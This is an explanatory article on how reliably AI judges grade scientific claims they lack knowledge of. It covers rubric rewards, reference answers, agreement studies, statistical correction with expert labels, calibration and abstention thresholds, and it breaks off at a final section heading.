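# Judging scientific claims that lie beyond an AI evaluator's knowledge

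## What is an AI judge, and when does a claim lie beyond its knowledge?

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output. It reads the output along with grading instructions and returns a verdict. Developers use AI judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because a program that compares a final number with the correct one can't grade an essay or a diagnosis. They can use the verdicts to compare models or to train the graded model to produce more answers like those that scored well.

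Many grading instructions concern truth, and a typical one is "The scientific claims are accurate." A judge can easily apply it to a statement about the composition of water, but less easily to one about an experiment run after the judge's training ended, or about a quantity for which physicists have two incompatible measurements. Unless the designers allow the judge to abstain (decline to give a verdict), it returns pass or fail in these cases too, and the verdict looks the same as any other.

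### From an answer to a score

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the basic judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing to grade, C is everything else the judge receives (the question, the grading instructions, perhaps a reference solution) and ŷ is the verdict. A judge may receive one answer or several side by side. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes judges that return a score from those that return a ranking or pick a winner.

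For long answers, developers often split the grading into criteria. A criterion is one written condition that an answer must meet, and a rubric is a list of criteria. The judge takes each criterion in turn and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A weighted average then turns the verdicts into one number:

reward = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where v is the verdict on a criterion and w its weight. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the number that tells a model how good its output was. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write sixteen answers to each question, had an AI judge score all sixteen, and adjusted the model towards the higher-scoring ones. If there is only one criterion, and a mechanical check such as a matching answer or a passing test decides it, the result is a verifiable reward and no judge is necessary.

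One of the training questions used by Gunjal and colleagues is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. It comes with a reference answer, which people accept as correct and a judge can use for comparison. The reference answer is one sentence: boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. OpenAI's o3-mini used the question and that sentence to write a rubric of seven criteria. Two are "essential" (weight 1.0 each), three are "important" (0.7 each), one is "optional" (0.3), and one describes a pitfall to avoid (0.9), so the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that names the wrong solvent but meets the other six criteria gets 4.3 of the 5.3, a reward of 0.81. The reference answer itself meets only the solvent and pitfall criteria, and would get 0.36. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge instead read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10. That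 judge can give a very low mark for a wrong conclusion, but the rubric does not require it to.

### Who writes the criteria

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the developer Anthropic, is an early case of an AI applying written rules. The researchers wrote roughly ten principles by hand. A model produced two responses to each of a large set of harmful prompts, and a model then chose the response that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained another model on those choices, and that model supplied the reward. AI labels replaced human ones only for harmlessness, while people still labelled helpfulness. This was a favourable setting for an AI judge, because it takes no specialist knowledge to see that advice on breaking into a neighbour's wifi is harmful.

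A year later, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4's verdicts on open-ended chat matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. AI judging then spread quickly, and the criteria became more specific. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). Few developers can pay for that much expert work, and Gunjal and colleagues had AI models write the rubrics for some 40,000 questions in medicine and science. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), the judge writes its own principles while producing the reward.

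The most recent systems need no human contribution. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a model drafts five rubrics for a task, and the pipeline keeps the one that best separates a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. Further steps add criteria for whatever the draft overlooked and remove misleading ones. The pipeline can use expert material but does not require it. A criterion counts as misleading if the weaker model's answers pass it more often than the stronger model's do, by more than ten percentage points. This filter is reasonable for most purposes, since stronger models usually give better answers, but it would also delete a true and relevant fact that the stronger model happens to get wrong.

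AI-written criteria are still worse than human ones on some measures. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave judges 1,147 pairs of answers and asked which was better, once with criteria the judge had written and once with criteria from human annotators. There was a 27% accuracy gap in favour of the human criteria. Many of the criteria missing from the AI-written lists were unstated requirements, such as rest stops on a walking tour for elderly visitors. In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) reports a similar shortfall in fine-grained, clinically grounded criteria. Both papers describe failures to choose the right criteria, but even a judge with perfect criteria may be unable to tell whether an answer meets them.

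### Why an accuracy criterion supplies no knowledge

The judge prompt in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) includes an example in which the criterion for a botanical answer requires the species *Daviesia longifolia*. A judge that has never come across the plant can grade this because the criterion contains the correct name, and the judge only has to compare it with the name in the answer. The criterion "the species is correctly identified" is also well worded, but it doesn't include the name, so the same judge would have to know the plant.

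Real judges receive open criteria. The prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a test of judges, requires that a claim "Is factually correct according to your knowledge", which explicitly bases the verdict on the judge's own knowledge. In *Rubricon* the judge receives the answer and a single criterion but not the original question, so any fact it needs must be in the criterion or in what the judge retains from training. Tkachenko and colleagues run each check three times to allow for random variation. Repetition makes the verdict more stable but doesn't supply facts the judge lacks.

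Gunjal and colleagues tried training with a generic rubric that used the same four criteria for every question. The first criterion was that the response contains correct information without factual errors. The generic rubric did worse than rubrics written for individual questions, which they attribute to generic criteria missing what each question requires. Because the other three criteria were also generic, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the accuracy criterion. A second comparison comes closer. Training with rubrics that a model wrote using a reference answer led to a score of 35.9% on HealthBench questions, compared with 32.0% for rubrics a model wrote without one and 34.8% for human-written rubrics. Access to the answer therefore made more difference than whether a person or a model wrote the rubrics.

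This is why careful designers settle the facts before they write the rubric. In *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, each task has a documented correct answer and a list of common errors before anyone drafts its criteria. Gunjal and colleagues likewise want every criterion to be gradable without specialist knowledge, so the writer, rather than the judge, must have that knowledge. The boric acid question shows what can happen when the writer lacks it. The question also asks about the effect of "immulcifiers", presumably a garbled "emulsifiers", which the reference answer does not mention. The AI writer copied the word into a criterion anyway, so a judge must now decide whether an answer correctly explains how immulcifiers change solubility.

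### Known to others, unknown to everyone, or disputed

A judge may be unable to tell whether a claim is accurate for three different reasons. Other people may know the answer, perhaps nobody knows it yet, or the claim may be a contested finding, on which competent researchers disagree after seeing the same evidence. Four short claims, all judged by the criterion "the claim is accurate", illustrate these reasons.

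An AI judge needs only its training to assess the claim that a water molecule contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but it can still make mistakes on claims this easy. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions in 2023, it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, though it could solve at least some of the problems when asked separately. Making it reason step by step reduced the failures to 6, and giving it a reference answer reduced them to 3. The sample is tiny and the model is long out of date, but step-by-step reasoning gave the judge no new information, so the fall from 14 to 6 suggests that some errors on easy claims occur because the judge doesn't use knowledge it has.

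A large current model probably learned in training that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. If the judge is a small, cheap model that did not, the fact can be supplied from the chemical literature through a reference answer, a criterion that names ethanol, or a search. You et al. survey judges that can search, run code or inspect files before they reach a verdict. A judge without such tools falls back on its prior expectations, and they warn that it may then penalise a valid approach simply because it is unfamiliar.

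*A compound that a laboratory announced last week conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature.* This invented claim raises two easily confused questions, whether the laboratory made the announcement and whether the compound really behaves this way. A search will settle the first, but a judge without search will struggle even with that. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy at checking claims fell from 70.07% on material from before 2024 to 48.74% on material from 2025. The newer claims may also have been harder in other ways, and newer models have later cutoffs, but every model has one. A judge also can't be relied on to report where its knowledge stops. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes models that state an early cutoff date while making things up about events well after their real one.

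Until other groups have made and measured the compound, there is no reference answer for whether it superconducts. A search returns the announcement, press coverage of it and perhaps some early doubts. A judge that accepts the claim on this basis has checked only that people are repeating it. The judge needs a proof or an experiment, depending on the field, or a way to grade the answer that does not depend on whether the claim is true.

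*The universe is expanding at 73 kilometres per second per megaparsec.* Measurements that use stars and supernovae tend to come out near this figure, but cosmologists infer a value closer to 67 from the microwave radiation left over from the early universe. A well-read judge already has both numbers, and more reading will mostly turn up more of the same dispute. Using 73 as the reference answer would make the grading consistent, but it would not make it correct. The judge needs a policy for disagreement. One option is to change the criterion to whether the answer reports both values and how researchers obtained them, which a judge can check. Another is to give some experts more weight than others, but someone then has to justify the weights.

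A claim can move between these groups. In ten years, the superconductor may be in textbooks, or it may still be in dispute. The practical danger is using a remedy that suits one group on a claim from another. A search tool is an excellent fix for the boric acid claim, but a system that does well on many claims of that sort can make people too confident in its judgments of claims from the other groups.

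### Counting a judge's mistakes

Ground truth is the actual correctness of a claim, as opposed to a judge's verdict on it: boric acid dissolves better in ethanol even if every judge marks the statement wrong. Many published figures on judges measure something else. The 80% that Zheng and colleagues reported is agreement with human preferences, and people can prefer a wrong answer. Tkachenko and colleagues rank the same answers under an AI-written and an expert-written rubric and report how well the two rankings agree, but one AI judge applies both rubrics. If it misjudges a fact in the same way under each, the comparison will not reveal it. (They separately report high agreement between their judge and experts who graded the same answers on the same criteria.)

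A false positive occurs when the judge accepts a wrong claim, for instance by passing an answer that says benzene. The term also applies to other criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) lists a case in which GPT-5.4 passed a requirement about the structure of some software tests because some of the tests met it, overlooking others that did not. The judge had all the information it needed, so a more careful judge would have avoided the error.

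Suppose a judge evaluates 1,000 claims, of which 100 are correct. The base rate, the share of all claims that are correct, is 10%. If the judge accepts 90 of the correct claims and 180 of the 900 wrong ones, its recall, the share of correct claims that it accepts, is 90%. Its precision, the share of accepted claims that are correct, is 90 out of 270, or 33%. If half of the 1,000 claims were correct instead, the judge would accept 450 correct claims and 100 wrong ones at the same rates, and its precision would rise to 82%. A judge that performs well on exam questions, where many of the answers are right, may therefore do badly on speculative new hypotheses, most of which are likely to be wrong.

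Computing any of these figures requires knowing which claims are correct. A chemist can tell whether the boric acid claim is correct, but nobody knows yet whether last week's superconductor claim is. The judge's precision on such claims has a definite value, but nobody can compute it yet.

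## How reliable are AI judges on questions they cannot answer, and can expert labels correct them?

Researchers can test how an AI judge grades answers when it lacks the knowledge to assess their accuracy. They can find questions that experts answer correctly and the judge gets wrong, then have the judge grade other models' answers to them. These questions are an imperfect substitute for new science because someone already knows the answers.

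### Judging and answering go together

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, ran this test in business and finance. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. One asks how a two-year telephone lease with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000 affects the accounts for the first nine months. The expert answer spreads the $21,000 evenly over the two years, which gives an expense of $7,875 for the nine months. A judge that would have recorded only the $3,000 paid so far as the expense has no obvious reason to object to an answer that does the same.

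The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the chat test that Zheng and colleagues introduced, and collected answers to all 200 questions from six models. Three expert annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers. The results exclude the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no consensus or agreed that they were not sure.

Five of the six models then served as judges. The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the experts using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They also knew from the experts' marks which questions each judge could answer as a candidate. The table gives κ for judges grading one answer at a time.

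| Judge | No reference, judge answers correctly | No reference, judge answers wrongly | Expert reference, judge answers correctly | Expert reference, judge answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

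Without a reference, every judge does badly on the questions it can't answer. An expert reference raises κ to between 0.56 and 0.81 on the same answers, so the poor grading came mostly from lacking the correct answer rather than from the answers being harder to grade. The individual figures are rough (GPT-4o's κ of 0.16 has a margin of 0.14 either way), but the pattern holds for four of the five judges, and the fifth, Yi, is weak throughout when it has no reference. The small Qwen model with an expert reference agrees with the experts more than GPT-4o does without one, so size doesn't make up for the missing answer.

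Asking the judge to write its own reference first doesn't solve the problem. When GPT-4o compared two answers using its own solution, κ was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the rest. On that second group, κ was higher, at 0.30, when it had no reference. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a judge should be trusted only if it can answer the question or has a correct reference. A developer who has no recorded answer can't check either condition.

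All of these judges date from 2024. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested a much stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, on the scientific literature about perovskite solar cells. Their 755 questions cover quantities such as the median efficiency of a group of devices or the number of papers that pass some threshold, and a program computes each correct answer from 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. The judge's κ was 0.98 when it had the computed answer and 0.56 when it did not. On questions that compare two materials or ask about a trend over several years, κ without the answer was at most 0.09, which is close to chance.

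So answering and judging remain linked, even though the models have improved greatly. An overall κ of 0.56 is still well above chance, presumably because some wrong answers look wrong to anyone who knows the field.

### Which way the errors go

Most studies find that when a judge can't tell whether an answer is right, it tends to accept it. *Judging the Judges* (2024) described each judge by the probability that it gives the correct verdict and the probability that it answers "correct" in the remaining cases. The second probability would be 0.5 for an unbiased guesser, but it was 0.99 for Llama 2 70B. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reported the same weakness in newer judges, which recognised right answers well but missed many wrong ones, and therefore overestimated the models they graded.

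Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges tended to credit wrong answers when they had no reference answer. They first tested what each judge knew about the task, then had it grade with and without a reference, in three languages. Adding a reference changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and in a subset that humans had annotated, the changes generally went towards the human verdict. The 85% is an extreme, but a developer who had used only the judge without a reference would not have known whether theirs was one of those settings.

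A judge's reliability also depends on how the criterion is worded. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three current judges rated explanations that models gave for denying a request. Asked whether the stated reasons were true, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated explanations that would help the requester succeed from those that would not (an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation), and they tracked faithfulness no better. One of the same judges, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.97 when asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, which it could work out from the case it was given. The judges answered yes to the broad question about correctness almost regardless of the explanation, and "the scientific claims are accurate" is a similarly broad criterion.

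Not every judge is generous, though. In the solar-cell test, Claude Opus 5.5, judging without the computed answers, accepted only 11% of the wrong answers and rejected 31% of the right ones. Because most answers were wrong, its precision was still only about 62%. A small judge, Qwen3-14B, accepted 46% of the wrong answers, and its precision of about 25% was hardly better than the base rate.

A judge's error rate also varies across the models it grades. One of the six systems could query the database directly, and 52.6% of its answers were right. Claude Opus 5.5 put that system's accuracy at 66.4% because it accepted 46.6% of the system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that retrieved text. An answer drawn from a database query apparently looks sound even when the query computed a mean instead of a median. Both small judges made a worse mistake, ranking first a model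 that looked nothing up and was right 4.2% of the time. A developer who trained a model on those verdicts would be rewarding confident answers from memory.

### What a reference answer can and can't fix

The expert references in the finance test worked because they were correct. To check this, Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that GPT-4o could answer and swapped in references of different quality. Average κ was 0.69 with expert-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that experts had verified, compared with 0.46 with no reference. It dropped to 0.21 with expert answers edited to contain a mistake, but was 0.50 with references from unrelated questions. Judges seem able to ignore an irrelevant reference but follow one that is subtly wrong. This is a practical risk, since 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions had a wrong result or invalid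 reasoning.

A reference can also be correct but incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges passed or failed 624 answers by comparing them with references. They wrongly passed 5 and wrongly failed 66, mostly where the reference list left out an acceptable answer. On 26 answers that the official labels marked wrong but annotators found factually correct, judges with only the references gave average scores of about 0.3, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch may mean only that the reference is incomplete. An original answer to a scientific question is particularly likely to be missing from the reference.

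Judges don't always follow the reference they receive, either. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones that contradicted what the judges had learned in training, and told the judges to grade against them. Each judge graded one answer that matched the false reference and one that gave the true answer. With false references, a judge that always follows the reference scores 100%, and one that grades from memory scores 0%. On SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 96% with the original references and 36% with randomly chosen false ones, while GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to about 50%. The gap nearly vanished when the false reference matched the judge's own mistaken answer, so the judges were able to carry out the comparison. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped only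 to a limited extent.

In this experiment, overriding the reference usually leads to the factually correct verdict, because the swapped reference is false. Krumdick and colleagues also saw a judge correctly overrule a bad reference. Overriding is dangerous when the reference records a new result that overturns the textbook and the judge still grades by the textbook. Science questions showed the largest drops, which Lee and colleagues attribute to how firmly models encode stable scientific facts.

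In the same data, GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on SciQ, and a version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons at length before answering lost 14 points, while the ordinary version lost 49. Replacing the reference answer with a plausible wrong one also did less harm than replacing it with a random one, which could be absurd, such as a man who never played football as the answer to a question about goalkeepers. A surprising but sensible scientific result is probably more like a plausible swap than a random one.

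### Showing the judge the source

When no reference answer exists, a developer can still show the judge the material the answer should be based on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compares the same judges with and without this material. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replies that the passages it retrieved don't settle the question. Without the passages, the judge passed this careful-sounding reply all three times. One passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and the judge flagged the reply when shown that passage.

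Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone. Chance is 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more made almost no difference to accuracy compared with supplying the document.

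A retrieved document helps a judge only if it contains the relevant fact. In the solar-cell test, up to eight retrieved passages raised Claude Opus 5.5's κ only from 0.56 to 0.58, since nobody can verify a median over hundreds of devices from eight passages. A document about something else can be worse than none. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, a judge made 12.4 unfounded complaints per error-free answer with no source, 7.5 with the correct source, and 20.9 with the source for a different question. A search on a claim made last week may well return only documents about something slightly different.

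Giving a judge a reference answer alongside the source can also make its judgments worse, depending on the type of question. On news summaries, a judge without the source article flagged 80% of the correct sentences as errors. With the article, it flagged 31%, but with both the article and a good human-written summary, it flagged 70%. An article has many acceptable summaries, and the judge seems to have treated whatever the reference summary left out as unsupported, even when the article supported it. The reference helped on short factual questions with one right answer, where balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither background knowledge nor a reference, 0.852 with the background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference alone.

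By the same logic, a reference should work better for a question about a melting point than for a request to explain a disputed mechanism, because two good explanations may have little in common. However, the evidence for the harm comes from only one collection of summaries and one judge, and another language model decided whether the problems the judge flagged matched the errors humans had marked. Kumar and colleagues also report that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set in advance.

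The same study also found that feedback from an uninformed judge can be worse than no feedback, which matters for training. When a model revised its answers to satisfy a judge that could not see the instructions, the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas simply telling the model to revise raised the share to 87%. The share fell nearly as much in a milder test that hid only the detailed requirements from the judge.

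### Correcting the judge with a few expert labels

References and sources improve individual verdicts. To learn only how often a model is right, evaluators can leave the verdicts as they are and correct the overall score. Experts grade a small random sample of the answers, the judge grades all of them, and the sample shows how far off the judge's verdicts are on average. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how much expert labour this can save.

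Three numbers describe the situation. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are right, p the share of right answers that the judge accepts (its recall), and q the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge's bias is the score it reports minus the true score:

bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

The first term measures the wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second measures the right answers it rejects. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 85% of its right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 68 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so it gives the model a score of 76%. It also rejects 12 right answers, so the bias is 8 − 12 = −4 percentage points. The judge is correct on 80 answers, the 68 right ones it accepts and the 12 wrong ones it rejects.

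The bias can distort rankings because it varies between models. Suppose a judge grades answers to yes-or-no questions by comparing them with its own. If a better model gets everything right that the judge does, plus some questions that the judge gets wrong, the judge marks those extra right answers as wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a judge ranks a set of strictly better models in exactly the reverse order. They also show that high agreement does little to ensure a correct ranking. With 80% agreement and no other information, only a gap of more than 40 points between two models guarantees that the judge ranks them correctly.

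To remove the bias, take n answers that experts have labelled and a much larger number N that only the judge has scored:

corrected score = (average judge score on the N answers) + (average of expert score minus judge score on the n answers)

In the example, the judge's average is 76%, and the sample shows on average that this is 4 points too low. Adding those 4 points gives the true 80%. This method is called prediction-powered inference. The corrected score is right on average however bad the judge is, but any one estimate is noisy because the correction comes from only n answers.

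The noise can even exceed that of ignoring the judge. With 100 expert labels, the plain average of the labels has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. The corrected score above has one of about 4.5 points, because the judge disagrees with the experts on a fifth of the answers and each disagreement adds noise. Statisticians therefore mix the two estimates:

final estimate = λ × (corrected score) + (1 − λ) × (average expert label)

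The best weight λ here is about 0.39, and with a very large N the standard error drops to 3.6 points. To get the same precision from labels alone would take about 122 of them. This ratio is the gain from using the judge, and it depends on a single quantity, the correlation ρ between the judge's verdict and the true score:

gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues give the squared correlation in terms of the same rates, with a for the share of all answers that the judge accepts:

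ρ² = b/(1 − b) × (p − a)² / (a(1 − a))

In the example this is 4 × 0.09² / (0.76 × 0.24), or about 0.18, and 1/(1 − 0.18) is about 1.22. The formula gives a ceiling for finite N, and having the judge score more answers does not raise it. They also prove that no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box does better with the same random samples.

Agreement with expert labels is a poor guide to how much expert labour a judge saves. If a model is right 90% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of its answers at random, the judge's verdicts match the expert labels 82% of the time and have zero bias. But the correlation ρ between verdicts and labels is also zero, so the judge saves no expert labour.

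### Why the gain stops at two

The paper's main result is that if a judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades is right, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the gain is at most 2.

The judge agrees with the truth when it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. The model's right answers include those the judge accepts and those it rejects by mistake. If the judge's rate of agreement is no higher than the model's accuracy, the judge must reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones, so at least half of its rejections are mistakes.

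The squared correlation is also the product of two differences. The first is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which can't exceed 1. The second is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of rejected answers that are right. At least half of the rejected answers are right, so the second difference can't exceed 0.5. If the judge accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, the product can't exceed 0.5 either. In the example, the differences are 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 and 0.895 − 0.50 = 0.395, and their product is about 0.18.

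A judge must be extremely accurate to get near the limit. Even one that caught every wrong answer from the model in the example, and rejected only an equal number of right ones, would give a gain of 1.6. In experiments on multiple-choice exam questions and chat, Dorner and colleagues found gains below two in almost every case, often well below. The clear exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little, but the gain stayed below two when the model under test was stronger than the judge.

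The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering, as when the judge checks answers against a key. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit on the gain rises from 2 to 4. The error rates that Han and colleagues report for Claude Opus 5.5 when it was given the computed answers imply a gain of roughly 30, but someone who has the key for every question hardly needs the expert labels.

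Without the key, the same judge's error rates imply a gain of about 1.45, even though the ceiling of two doesn't apply here because the judge was right far more often than the systems it graded. For the best system, which queried the database and whose performance is most worth knowing, the gain is about 1.2, so an evaluator would save about a sixth of the labels.

Reducing the number of labels by that much, or even by half, is worthwhile when each label takes an expert an hour, but the number the evaluator needs is still of the same order of magnitude as before.

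### When nobody can supply the labels

The method assumes that the expert labels are true and come from a random sample of the answers under evaluation. Experts make mistakes, but for new science sampling is the bigger obstacle. If the answers concern results that nobody has confirmed, experts can't label a random sample of them. They can label only the answers that are already settled, or answers to other, older questions, so the correction measures the judge's bias on those.

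Suppose the 4-point correction above comes from textbook questions, and the evaluator applies it to a batch of new hypotheses, 10% of which are true. On this unfamiliar material, the judge accepts 60% of the true hypotheses and 50% of the false ones, so it accepts 51% overall. Adding the 4 points gives an estimate that 55% are true, when only 10% are.

A more careful evaluator would carry over the judge's two acceptance rates instead of the bias, because the rates don't automatically change with the share of true claims. If the judge accepts 85% of true claims and 40% of false ones, an overall acceptance rate of 51% implies that (0.51 − 0.40)/(0.85 − 0.40), or 24%, of the claims are true. This is closer but still more than double the real figure. The estimate would be exact if the acceptance rates stayed the same on new material, but the finance test gives good reason to doubt that they do,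 because agreement with experts collapsed specifically on the questions the judges couldn't answer.

Where people can grade the answers, modelling a judge's error rates works well. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes using five human-annotated datasets to estimate how often each judge wrongly accepts or rejects answers. The largest error in the corrected scores was 1.2%, half that of the best ensemble of 14 models.

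*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate together with the judge's two error rates, and keeps the error rates within limits. If other evidence showed that a judge's error rates fell within such limits, the method might at first seem to remove the need for labels on the new questions.

The method as they tested it doesn't go that far. It uses a set of human labels to set its limits, which are ranges with a 75% probability of containing the true error rate, and it assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers are independent samples from the same model. It allows the estimate to be slightly biased in exchange for less noise, which helps most when labels are few. Its average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when the researchers also grouped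 the answers by the judge's confidence.

Shen and colleagues mention that limits could come from external sources, and they show that wrong limits introduce bias. Even correct limits may leave the share of true claims very uncertain. For the batch in which the judge accepted 51% of hypotheses, suppose we knew that it accepts between 60% and 90% of true claims and between 30% and 50% of false ones. The share of true claims could still be anywhere from about 3% to 70%. More verdicts from the same judge would make the 51% estimate more precise but leave that range almost unchanged.

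## When should a judge decline to give a verdict?

A developer who corrects a judge's average score still doesn't know which of its verdicts are wrong. If the judge attaches a confidence to each verdict, the developer can use the confident ones and treat the rest as abstentions. How well this works depends on how reliably the stated confidence predicts whether a verdict is right.

### What a confidence of 80% should mean

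A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 claims an 80% probability of being correct, about 80 of them are. To measure calibration error, evaluators group claims by stated probability and find the gap in each group between that probability and the share of correct claims. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If only 60% of the claims rated 80% are correct, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

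A low calibration error doesn't make a judge useful. Suppose 10% of a batch of hypotheses are true, and a judge assigns each of them a probability of 10%. It is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone find the true ones. The Brier score takes both problems into account. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. For a claim that has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected scores are:

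- stating 0.7: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21
- stating 1.0: 0.7 × (1 − 1)² + 0.3 × (1 − 0)² = 0.30

A judge that believes a claim has a 0.7 probability of being true can't improve its expected Brier score by reporting a different number. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so exaggerating confidence can't improve the expected score.

Calibration also depends on the task. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a judge can rank answers equally well on two tasks while its probabilities are usable on only one.

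### Accept, reject or abstain

In selective judging, the judge gives a verdict only when its confidence passes a threshold. The share of claims that receive a verdict is its coverage. Suppose a judge is confident about 600 of 1,000 claims and is right on 95% of those, but on only 60% of the other 400. If it judges all 1,000, it makes 190 mistakes, an error rate of 19%. If it judges only the 600, it makes 30 mistakes, an error rate of 5% with 60% coverage. Abstaining lowers the error rate whenever confident verdicts are right more often than the others, even if the confidence figures are inaccurate.

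The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose the loss is 4 for accepting a wrong claim, 1 for rejecting a correct one and 0.5 for abstaining, perhaps because a person then has to look at the claim. If the claim is correct with probability p, the expected loss is 4(1 − p) for accepting it and p for rejecting it.

| Probability that the claim is correct | Accept | Reject | Abstain | Cheapest |
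|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Accept |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Abstain |
| 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Reject |

Accepting has a lower expected loss than abstaining when 4(1 − p) < 0.5, so the judge should accept when p > 0.875. Rejecting has a lower expected loss than abstaining when p < 0.5, so the judge should reject below 0.5 and abstain between the two thresholds.

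If the same judge couldn't abstain, it should accept above 80% and reject below it. At exactly 80%, either verdict has an expected penalty of 0.8, so abstaining is worthwhile only if its penalty is lower. If that penalty were just 0.1, the threshold for accepting would rise to 97.5% and the threshold for rejecting would fall to 10%, so the judge would decide only the clearest cases. When the verdicts are used as a training signal, the judge's penalty for abstaining also depends on what reward the trained model gets for an answer the judge won't assess.

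The rule fails if the judge's confidence is miscalibrated. Suppose a judge assigns 90% confidence to claims that are correct 60% of the time. It accepts them at an average loss of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 each, more than three times the loss from abstaining. An underconfident judge wastes effort by abstaining too often. If it assigns 60% confidence to claims that are correct 95% of the time, it abstains at a loss of 0.5 each, when accepting them would have an average loss of 0.2.

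Overconfidence is the usual problem. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the stated confidence of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1-0528 clustered between 90% and 100%, while their accuracy was far lower. GPT-4o's calibration error was between 39 and 47 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. When they gave yes-or-no verdicts, every model's average confidence was above 95% for both right and wrong verdicts. Moving the confidence threshold for declining does little to help such a judge, because its confidence hardly distinguishes right verdicts from wrong ones.

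### Do models abstain when they should?

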